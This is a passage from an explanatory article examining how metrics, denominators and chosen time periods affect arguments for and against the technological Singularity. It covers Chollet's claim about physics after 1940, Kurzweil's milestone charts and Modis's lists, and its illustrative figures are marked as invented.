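# Metrics and time periods in arguments against the Singularity, including the claim that physics slowed after 1940

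## The claim about physics after 1940 and the argument it was meant to defeat

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted period in which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The writers who did most to shape the idea were the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, the science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil around 2000. Many supporters argue that because technological change has sped up for centuries, it will continue to speed up until nobody can keep pace.

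Some critics of the Singularity dispute the claim that progress has been accelerating. In 2012 François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued that science advances at a steady pace, and remarked that physics might have achieved slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. His remark is the best-known example of a common approach in this debate, comparing two past periods to infer whether progress is accelerating.

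### Good's feedback loop and Kurzweil's curve

People use the word "Singularity" for at least two different arguments, and only one of them is about the past.

The older argument comes from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is mainly about how to build such a machine out of artificial neural circuits, but Good expected that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next faster or larger.

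The philosopher David Chalmers later set this out in three steps in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). In his account, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds unless a disaster, a deliberate halt or something similar prevents it. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, so the argument does not need a quick timetable. None of its premises describes how fast science has advanced so far.

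Chalmers distinguishes this from what he calls a speed explosion, which does start from an observed trend in computer hardware. Suppose processors double in speed every two years, and human-level AI then takes over designing them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit if physics allowed it. Either explosion could happen without the other.

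Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues from the history of technology and describes two kinds of feedback. People use the tools of one stage of technology to build the next, so the rate of progress rises. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself grows. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, and then another takes over. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. He calls the nearly vertical part of this curve the Singularity, where change amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He also describes machines that redesign their own thinking, but he predicts them by extending the curve, so his argument depends on the historical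 record showing acceleration.

Vinge's argument falls between the two. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) opens, much as Kurzweil might, by calling the acceleration of technology "the central feature of this century". But Vinge expects the change to come from creating minds more intelligent than people, and says that without them there would only be "a glut of technical riches". He uses history mainly to date the change. Largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, he says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also says that if the Singularity never came, hardware performance would level off and no machine would ever "wake up". A slowdown in chips could thus have defeated his forecast, but a slowdown in physics would matter only if it led to one in chips.

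In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen, who later co-wrote the survey that Chollet cited, reduces Vinge's case to a chain of three events: people build computers of at least human intelligence; those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the world changes beyond recognition. He asks what probability a reasonable person could give each event if the one before it has happened. The chain does not include past rates of scientific progress.

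Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of Good's version, complained in the 2000s that people mash these positions into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) points out that their strong forms contradict each other. Someone who extends the present hardware trend to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI won't change the trend. If Good is right, progress would be much faster than the trend.

A finding that science has advanced at a constant pace would directly contradict Kurzweil. It would count against Good's argument only if we also assume that research by machines will progress the way research by people has.

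Good's version dominates the present debate. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger one. Some people still use "singularity" more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a claim that Riemer and Peter (2026) reject in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

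### Chollet's argument in 2012

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, takes aim at a Singularity that joins both arguments. He describes Good's loop, and then says that its believers expect it within a few decades because they think science progresses exponentially. He finds the notion of an intelligence explosion senseless on other grounds, which have to do with the definition of intelligence, but he leaves those aside as unnecessary. To show that science is linear would be enough. (Linear growth adds equal amounts in equal times; exponential growth adds equal percentages.) His reasoning comes down to six steps:

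1. The resources that go into science have grown exponentially. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and in the twentieth century it seems to have risen tenfold every 50 years. Computing power has grown exponentially as well.
2. Each discovery also helps later research along, by supplying knowledge and tools.
3. Understanding has nevertheless grown only linearly.
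4. Within a given field, then, important discoveries must be getting exponentially harder to make, and this cancels out the growth in resources.
5. An AI that does research on AI would run into the same rising difficulty.
6. Its progress would therefore stall, unless someone kept supplying it with exponentially more computing power, in which case it might manage linear progress or somewhat better.

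Step 4 describes diminishing returns, where each unit of effort yields less progress than the one before. Chollet supports it with a toy mathematical model and examples. He writes that physicists had made the big discoveries in quantum physics by 1930, and that no one in information theory will ever surpass the 1948 paper that founded the field.

In step 3, which concerns physics, Chollet says that people did not "get" physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and adds that its progress in 1940–1990 "might even have been slightly less significant" than in 1890–1940. The second remark is the better test, because linear growth brings equal gains in two successive half-centuries, while exponential growth always brings more in the later one. An equal or smaller later gain is therefore evidence against exponential growth, at least for those hundred years. The figure of 50 shows much less,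 because understanding could grow exponentially and still rise far less than fiftyfold in half a century. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies a quantity by only about 2.7 over that time, and a fiftyfold rise would take more than 8 per cent a year.

Chollet hedges the comparison heavily. He uses the word "might", claims only a slight difference, and describes linear progress as a whole as "the general impression you get". He promises to argue outside the realm of opinion, but then offers a model meant to explain a linear history that he has not measured. He acknowledges this at the end, where he says that someone would need to gather data, that he has no time to do it, and that readers should take the model as something they read on "a random blog". Anyone who cites the physics sentence as a finding is claiming more than he did. He later added a note at the top of the essay saying that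 a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Nielsen, which reports a survey of physicists, supplies data for the hypothesis.

Chollet is much more critical of the other side's numbers. He writes that claims of exponential progress usually rest on "the most bogus metrics", such as the number of US patents per year, which in his view tracks how many people work in a field rather than how fast the field advances. The objection is reasonable, because if each researcher produces papers and patents at a fairly constant rate, a rising count shows only that there are more researchers. But in 2012 he did not propose a replacement.

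He did so later, in an interview recorded after the survey came out, the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*. There he again dismisses papers and patents as signs of resource consumption, and proposes to look at the "temporal density of significance". This means listing the major discoveries, asking experts to rate the significance of each, and checking whether the significance per year rises. Someone else could at least repeat this procedure. In the same interview he calls his view that AI would meet the same friction as human science "my intuition", and says he is not trying to prove anything.

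### The 2017 version

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which reproduces the passage on physics. Chollet now compares 1900–1950 with 1950–2000, and writes that physics made no greater progress in the later period, when "we did, arguably, about as well". He adds that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine has made linear progress for decades on essentially all of its metrics, though he names none of them there.

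Both periods had moved ten years later. The earlier one lost the 1890s, the decade of X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and gained the 1940s, while the later one lost the 1940s and gained the 1990s. The verdict had also softened, from perhaps slightly less progress to about the same. The change of dates may explain that, or Chollet may have changed his mind; he measured nothing on either occasion, so there is no way to tell. The softening does little to weaken his main thesis, because linear growth would produce equal progress in both periods. But he also describes modern scientific progress as "measurably linear", which is a much stronger claim than the "impression" of 2012, and the passage contains no measurement of physics to support it. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the claim about recent history but denies that it counts against self-improving AI.

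Chollet now works on speeding science up. He co-founded Ndea, whose profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" that is to run on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. This suggests that he does not regard the historical pace of science as fixed, but it is hardly a retraction, since the profile is promotional and one can hope for much faster science without believing in an intelligence explosion.

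### Choosing the measure and the dates

The charge against Chollet's comparison is that he chose both the metric and the window without a rule. A metric is the quantity used to represent progress, such as papers, prizes, inventions, economic output or test scores. A window is the start and end dates of the period being measured or compared. A denominator is what a count of progress is divided by, such as years, people, researchers or money. Total progress is everything achieved in a window, often expressed per year, while research productivity is progress per unit of research effort.

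Research productivity can fall while total progress holds steady. With Chollet's own figures, if the number of scientists rises tenfold from one half-century to the next while the gain in understanding stays the same, total progress per year is unchanged but research productivity falls by 90%. Chollet believes that science is progressing as fast as ever but has become dramatically less efficient, and he therefore predicts that total progress will slow when resources stop growing. Only his aside about "slightly less" suggests that total progress in physics has already fallen.

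His comparison has a time window and an implied denominator, years, but no metric. He does not explain why the two periods should meet in 1940, or why an essay from 2012 should stop counting in 1990. He may have innocently chosen the dates as round numbers, but a reader still cannot know how many other pairs of dates would have reversed his conclusion.

The same charge applies to the believers. Kurzweil writes that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. He is comparing periods of 900, 100 and 20 years without giving a unit of change. He has also charted lists of milestones, which critics can at least count. His 20,000 years of progress do have a unit, a year of progress at the 2001 rate, but he has no independent way to measure it. A rate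 that doubles smoothly every decade yields about 15,000 such years over a century, and more if the doubling speeds up, as Kurzweil assumes. The total follows from the assumed growth rate, so it isn't evidence for that rate.

Vinge offers an impression much like Chollet's, but in the opposite direction. He recalls that when he began writing, new ideas took decades to sink into the culture, and that by 1993 the lead time seemed "more like eighteen months". He allows that this could just be him "losing my imagination as I get old".

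## How the choice of scale, denominator and period changes the answer

People can agree on every fact in the history of science and still disagree about whether it has sped up. When Chollet wrote in 2017 that progress was linear, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) that it "has been accelerating", because scientists use each advance to make the next. Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems progress linearly, and Yudkowsky answered in the MIRI reply that world economic output has grown exponentially. The three have different quantities in mind, and none of them disputes a date or a discovery.

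### Four shapes of growth

Let A be the amount of knowledge, A₀ the starting amount, t time and k a constant that sets the pace of growth. The rate at which A is growing at a given moment is dA/dt. In the logistic formula, K is the ceiling on A.

| Growth | Rate of change | Amount after time t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | A₀ + kt |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A₀e^(kt) |
| Hyperbolic (simplest case) | dA/dt = kA² | A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) |
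| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)) |

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, while hyperbolic growth adds a rising percentage. If the starting value A₀ is 1 and the rate constant k is 0.01 per year, a quantity growing exponentially doubles every 69 years. One growing hyperbolically takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and the formula reaches infinity after 100 years. Logistic growth starts like exponential growth and then levels off.

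In his 2012 simulation, Chollet gave a field a pool of possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, and let researchers choose from the pool one after another. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. These drops are 61% and 21%, whereas the exponential decrease Chollet describes would remove the same percentage each time. The simulation does produce diminishing returns, but at least at the start they don't follow the exponential pattern he needs to cancel out exponentially growing resources.

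In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gets linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth from a single formula, dA/dt = kAʳ. Growth is linear when r is 0, exponential when r is 1, and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1. He also shows that other formulas give growth faster than exponential that never reaches infinity. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate could keep rising this way forever without the total becoming infinite, though many people would call that growth hyperbolic.

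Some economists have tried to settle the shape of growth by argument alone. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper's argument that r must equal 1, because a higher r would make knowledge infinite at a finite future date and a lower r would mean that knowledge began from zero at a finite past date. Sandberg objects that a model can fit one period well without holding for all time. If so, r can only be determined from data, which always cover a limited period.

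### Why early logistic growth looks exponential

In the logistic formula, the term (1 − A/K) slows growth as A approaches the ceiling, K. It reduces growth by 1% when A is 1% of the ceiling, which nobody would notice in real data, and by half when A is half the ceiling. The table below compares an exponential series that doubles every decade with a logistic series that has the same k and a ceiling of 1,000.

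| Decades elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Logistic | 10 | 20 | 39 | 75 | 244 | 393 | 564 | 721 | 912 |

After three decades the logistic series is only about 7% lower. After ten, the exponential one is 11 times as high.

Someone who saw only the first three decades of the logistic series would call it exponential. Someone who saw only decades 5 to 8, with gains of 148, 171 and 157, would call it linear with a little noise. Someone who compared the gain of 328 in decades 6–8 with the gain of 191 in decades 8–10 would report a slowdown. Each description is correct for its period, so a believer and a critic might be looking at different parts of the same curve.

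Sandberg thinks a logistic curve could suit knowledge, if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts and the remaining ones get harder to find. The physicist Theodore Modis goes further in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), where he holds that all natural growth is logistic and that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Ord agrees that exponential growth eventually meets some limit, but points out that the limit may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case a model without a limit could predict well over an enormous range. Knowing that a limit exists is therefore of little use unless we know roughly where it is.

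Kurzweil wrote of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis plotted one exponential at four vertical scales and showed that the apparent knee moved from about time 70 to about time 7, so its position depends on how someone draws the graph. That criticism is sound, but he then contradicted it by using the knee to estimate ceilings. He argued from world population, American oil production and computer chips that growth stops at less than 100 times the level of the knee. The estimate is shaky even on his own population figures. If the population explosion began around 1950, the knee was at 28% of the expected ceiling, but if it began in the seventeenth century, as some historians say, the knee was at 8%.

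### An invented record of discoveries

The following figures are invented and don't describe real physics. Suppose a panel has awarded points to every discovery in some science, and the points for each decade add up as follows.

| 1890s | 1900s | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

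Chollet's 2012 windows give 45 points for 1890–1940 and 40 for 1940–1990, a fall of 11%. His 2017 windows give 40 points for 1900–1950 and 43 for 1950–2000, a rise of 7.5%. Each discovery has the same score in both comparisons, but the 2017 windows drop the high-scoring 1890s and move the low-scoring 1940s from the later period to the earlier one. Longer windows can matter even more with real data. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that growth in output per person in the leading economies had not sped up since 1900, but that growth rates had risen over 300 years.

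The denominator so far has been years, but it could also be researchers. If the research workforce grows tenfold from one half-century to the next, as Chollet estimated, points per unit of workforce fall from 45 to 4 in the first comparison (91%) and from 40 to 4.3 in the second (89%), so the disagreement over dates hardly matters.

Almost all of that fall comes from the denominator. The scientists of 1940–1990 would have needed 450 points to keep research productivity level. If they had doubled the earlier total to 90, their productivity would still have fallen by 80%. In *Scientific stagnation*, the essayist Gwern gives a similar example that starts from an assumed fall in productivity. World population rose about 3.75-fold between 1900 and 2000. If the number of scientists rose only that much, and each was half as productive as before, they would still have produced more than 1.8 times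 as much in total. Gwern notes that someone who compared only the totals could easily dismiss all talk of stagnation.

Dividing by headcount also assumes that ten times as many researchers should make ten times as many discoveries. Economists often assume a smaller increase, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and need to coordinate. If potential output grew with the square root of the workforce, ten times as many researchers would raise it only about 3.2-fold, and the two falls would shrink to 72% and 66%. Both are still steep declines, but when the periods meet in 1940, the difference between a fall of 91% and one of 72% comes entirely from the assumption about how output scales with the number of researchers.

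The right denominator depends on the question. Points per year measure whether knowledge is arriving faster, which Kurzweil's argument requires. Points per researcher measure whether discoveries are getting harder to make, which is how Chollet explains linear progress.

A claim about exponential growth concerns percentages, so it also depends on the stock of knowledge at the start. Suppose physics had accumulated 20 points by 1890. The 45 points added over the next half-century then amount to growth of 225%, while the 40 points added after 1940, to a stock of 65, amount to only 62%. If the stock in 1890 was 400 points, growth falls from 11% to 9%. The growth rate therefore collapses for someone who thinks that modern physics more or less began around 1890, but barely changes for someone who gives full credit to Newton and Maxwell.

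| Measure | 1890–1940, then 1940–1990 | 1900–1950, then 1950–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 45, then 40 | 40, then 43 |
| Points per unit of workforce | 45, then 4 | 40, then 4.3 |
| Growth, if the 1890 stock was 20 | 225%, then 62% | 133%, then 61% |
| Growth, if the 1890 stock was 400 | 11%, then 9% | 9.8%, then 9.6% |
| Growth, if the 1890 stock was 1,000 | 4.5%, then 3.8% | 4.0%, then 4.1% |

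In the last row, the windows that start in 1900 show a slight acceleration even in percentage terms. The starting stock also affects how well a comparison of half-centuries can distinguish linear from exponential growth. If the stock was 20 in 1890, exponential growth at the initial rate would have added 146 points in 1940–1990, more than three times the 45 that linear growth would have added. If the stock was 400, exponential growth would have added only 50 points, and a panel would have to score a century of discoveries to within a few per cent to distinguish that from 45.

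### What a point means

All of this arithmetic assumes that ten points are worth twice as much as five, and that a point in 1900 is worth the same as a point in 1980.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which is about measuring AI, uses temperature to explain the difference. Two degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one degree, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Such a statement does make sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Celsius is an interval scale, which lies between ordinal and ratio scales. Its degrees are equal steps, so we can compare rises in temperature but can't say that one temperature is twice another. Exam marks are easier to misinterpret. Six out of ten is 50% more marks than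 four out of ten, but that doesn't mean one pupil is 50% better at mathematics.

Chollet's two remarks about physics require different scales. He needs a ratio scale to deny that people understood physics "50 times better" in 1990 than in 1940, as does anyone who asserts it. His remark that the gain in 1940–1990 was slightly smaller than the gain in 1890–1940 compares two differences, so it requires at least an interval scale.

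Perhaps we can only rank states of knowledge. Almost everyone would agree that physicists knew more in 1940 than in 1890, and more again in 1990. If we number those three states 1, 2 and 3, progress is linear. If we number them 1, 2 and 4, it is exponential, and if we number them 1, 3 and 4, it is slowing down. All three numberings preserve the ranking, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one.

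The same change can be applied to the invented record. With a stock of 20 points in 1890, the totals are 20, 65 and 105 in 1890, 1940 and 1990. On a new scale that doubles with every ten old points, they become 4, about 91 and about 1,448. The gain in the later half-century is then nearly 16 times the gain in the earlier one, whereas in the old points it was slightly smaller. There is a case for such a scale because discoveries combine with one another, and ten independent techniques allow about a thousand combinations (2 to the power of 10). Someone who judges knowledge by what people can do with it might reasonably let discoveries multiply, while someone who judges it by the number of separate things understood would add them up. Chollet's later proposal in the AI Podcast interview, to sum expert ratings of significance, assumes addition.

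In January 2018 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a blog post by Ed Felten with a graph of the best chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Felten suggested that designing better machines might follow the same pattern, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality.

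Replying in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating Elo gives a rating that makes exactly the same predictions, and that this rating, which he called ExpElo, would have grown exponentially. Exponentiating turns any linear measure into an exponential one, and taking logarithms does the reverse. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, which raised their odds against a fixed opponent by about 33% a year.

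Felten nevertheless preferred Elo, because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. The early date is an advantage, since nobody chose the scale to win this argument. But the federation wanted to sort human players, and the equal width of its classes doesn't prove that each covers an equal amount of skill. A reader, Sami Liedes, commented that we only have an ordering of players, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess" but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Even that measure is open to argument, since a program that goes from 2% errors to 1% has halved its mistakes but raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

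Some facts don't depend on the scale. Elo and ExpElo rank players in the same order, and perfect play caps both. Ord adds that if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does so at the same date. This doesn't hold for every rescaling. The average time a machine runs between failures could go to infinity simply because its reliability had reached 100%. Ord also says that probably nobody in the field expects literal infinity. The dispute is over whether progress is linear, exponential or faster, and because that depends on the unit, a graph can't settle it until the two sides agree on one.

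### Finding a pattern by choosing freely

The invented record allows 30 comparisons between adjacent periods of equal length, if each period lasts one to five whole decades. Fourteen show a fall, thirteen a rise and three a tie. Any of them would look natural in an essay, because all the dates are round numbers.

Noise alone can produce results like these, including the fall from 45 to 40. The decades average about 8.5 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of just under 2. If that scatter is random and the underlying pace never changes, two successive half-centuries will differ by five points or more about 40% of the time.

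People making these arguments can also choose among many metrics. For pure science alone, Gwern lists people or money per breakthrough or per paper, the age at which scientists make discoveries, citations, awards, and the judgment of later historians, and there are separate lists for commercial research and the wider economy. If someone tries 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing an impressive slowdown when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one will show it is 64%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but each can be used with many periods and several denominators, which raises it.

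Honest people can still choose metrics and dates that favour their own view. A critic of the Singularity might compare 1900–1950 with 1950–2000 in the invented record and find a small rise. Surprised, she looks for a flaw and decides that 1940 is a better dividing line because research was organised differently after that date. She now finds the fall she expected and stops looking. A believer who began with the 1940 line might object that the war depressed the 1940s and unfairly lowered the later period, and move the line to 1950. Both reasons are sensible, but each person looked for one only after an unwelcome result. Fixing the metric and the dates beforehand would have prevented both changes.

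The same thing can happen even if every writer makes only one comparison and reports it faithfully, because readers repeat striking results and forget dull ones such as "about the same as before". Someone who sees only a comparison that was repeated can't tell how many forgotten ones would have contradicted it.

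## Lists of milestones and inventions

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", published in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point on the chart marks a major event in the history of the universe, life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the number of years by the same amount. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, as the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

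Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, describes three versions of the chart in the book, two with both axes logarithmic and one with only the vertical axis logarithmic. He could not trace the data behind one of them. Another uses dates collected by Modis, who has argued against the Singularity for two decades.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 302 dates from 13 lists of turning points and grouped them into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) complained that Kurzweil had built his case on these dates, and described their weaknesses. Boyer had sent a list without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another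 list was Modis's own guesses, and another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

The data are weakest for the most recent period, which matters most for a forecast. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis wrote his own partly to fill that gap. Sagan scaled the history of the universe to a single calendar year, in which one second represents about 475 years. His entries for the last 5,000 years are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one per second, and show no acceleration. Modis suspected that Sagan had filled in his calendar unit by unit.

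### Extending the line

Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to August 2005, the month before his post, and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would reach human intelligence and objected only to the chart.

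Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one in his chart of how long communication technologies took to reach mass use. He is right that the line cannot extend into the future, because a logarithmic axis has no zero and the present lies infinitely far along it. But Drum extended the line only through 30 years that had already passed, and if it described a law of history, it should have held for those years too.

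Kurzweil also calls the trend exponential, but his own chart shows a straight line on two logarithmic axes. Korotayev points out that exponential growth would appear as a curve on such axes, and only a power law, such as hyperbolic growth, appears as a straight line. He fitted a hyperbola to Modis's dates, which gave 2.054 / (2029 − t) milestones per year, where t is the calendar year. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.999), and the formula reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect that to happen, and thinks the date more probably marks when the pace begins to slow.

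The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that any such chart will place the singularity at "now", whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800, and one drawn a thousand years from now will place it then.

### Why lists accelerate by themselves

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) showed how the pattern could arise without any acceleration in history. Someone listing important events over a very long period may also want to include a few recent ones, which would be crowded together at one end of an ordinary timeline. The usual solution is a logarithmic timeline, with equal spaces between 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and it is natural to spread the events evenly along it.

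Let aᵢ be the age of event i, counting from the oldest. Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline means that log aᵢ − log aᵢ₊₁ is always the same, so each age is a fixed fraction r of the one before:

aᵢ₊₁ = r × aᵢ

The gap between the two events is then

aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁ = (1 − r) × aᵢ

The gap is proportional to the age. If r is one half, an event 10,000 years ago is followed by others 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years ago, with gaps of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years. Plotted against age on logarithmic axes, these gaps form a straight line like Kurzweil's. The number of events per year is 1 divided by the gap, so it forms a hyperbola that reaches infinity when the list-maker is writing.

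Korotayev fitted this same shape, and his constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 0.51. We cannot tell from his fit, however close, whether history accelerated or people spaced their events evenly on a logarithmic timeline. He also cites a similar series, with a singularity in 2027, that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently in Moscow, and he takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity. But two list-makers living at the same time would also agree if they spaced their events the same way. The derivation also explains Drum's result. If r is about one half, events a month ago should be about two weeks apart, which is close to the week he read off the chart.

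Recency bias tends to make list-makers include more events, or rate them higher, the closer the events are to the present. The blog post gives the example of someone today who reduces the century before 1600 to "the Reformation", but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the Internet and the human genome for the century before 2000. Someone living in 1600 would have found just as many important events in the preceding century.

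Modis's method may strengthen the effect. He sorted his dates into time bins that grow longer with age, and in the 2002 study he chose the bins so that each would contain one cluster. If important events had happened at a constant rate and someone sorted them into bins covering 10–20 years ago, 20–40, 40–80 and so on, the average ages in these bins would be about 15, 30 and 60 years, and a list of the averages would appear to show steady acceleration. Binning can't explain everything, because the unsorted dates also crowd towards the present.

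### A test on 14 milestones

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives a shorter list that covers only human history. The first two columns below are Modis's, and the other two are derived from them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Fraction of previous age | Years until next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | – | 400,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 0.43 | 200,000 |
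| Earliest burials | 100,000 | 0.33 | 60,000 |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 0.40 | 29,930 |
| First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 0.25 | 4,620 |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 0.54 | 2,914 |
| Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 0.47 | 1,121 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 0.56 | 928 |
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 487 | 0.34 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 0.41 | 103 |
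| Modern physics, electricity, radio, car, aeroplane | 97 | 0.49 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 0.53 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 0.10 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | −23 | – | unknown |

If the milestones were perfectly even on a logarithmic timeline, every number in the third column would be the same. The first 11 steps are fairly even. Each milestone's age is between 0.25 and 0.56 of the previous one's, while the ages fall from 700,000 years to 51. The next step, from 51 years to 5, breaks the pattern only because Modis counts back from 2000. Counted from 2026, when he published the table, that step goes from 77 years to 31, a fraction of 0.40, and only the step to AI breaks the pattern.

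The pattern also holds despite large changes in the dates. In the 2012 list, Modis put *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000. The new list reverses their order and more than doubles the age of fire. The old list also had the invention of agriculture as a separate milestone at 19,200 years ago, while the new one combines it with the first cities at 10,070. Yet in the old list, too, each milestone after *Homo sapiens*, up to DNA, is between 0.34 and 0.62 times as old as the one before it. This is easier to explain if the spacing comes from how people make lists than if it comes from the events.

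We can test Kelly's example of Franklin by taking the nine milestones up to the Renaissance and counting their ages back from 1800. Each milestone's age is then between 0.24 and 0.53 times the previous one's, so Franklin would have found roughly the same line, pointing to his own time. Moving the end date by 200 years barely changes the age of an event 10,000 years ago, so we can't tell from the older milestones whether the line points to 1800, 2000 or 2200. We can tell only from the last few, which are the most exposed to recency bias.

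None of this rules out a real acceleration. An unbiased list would look like the one above if the pace of change had really risen along a hyperbola that ends near the present. Population growth could also be responsible. Before *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, its author had argued in another post that population growth could explain the acceleration of the last two thousand years, and left open how much to attribute to each cause. Lists compiled in 1800 and 1900 could help to separate the explanations. If they include many events from the decades just before they were compiled, and later lists include fewer from those same decades, recency bias is at work.

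In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. He asked whether the acceleration might only be apparent, because people forget old events and overrate new ones. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people are unlikely to forget the most important milestones. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten.

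That answer deals with forgetting, but list-makers also merge old events. Modis puts the Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method in one milestone, although they span the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries. He gives the Internet and AI one each, although he dates them only 28 years apart. In 2012 he used social media as an example of something that people overrate because it is new, but it now appears in his fourteenth milestone.

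### Modis's forecasts

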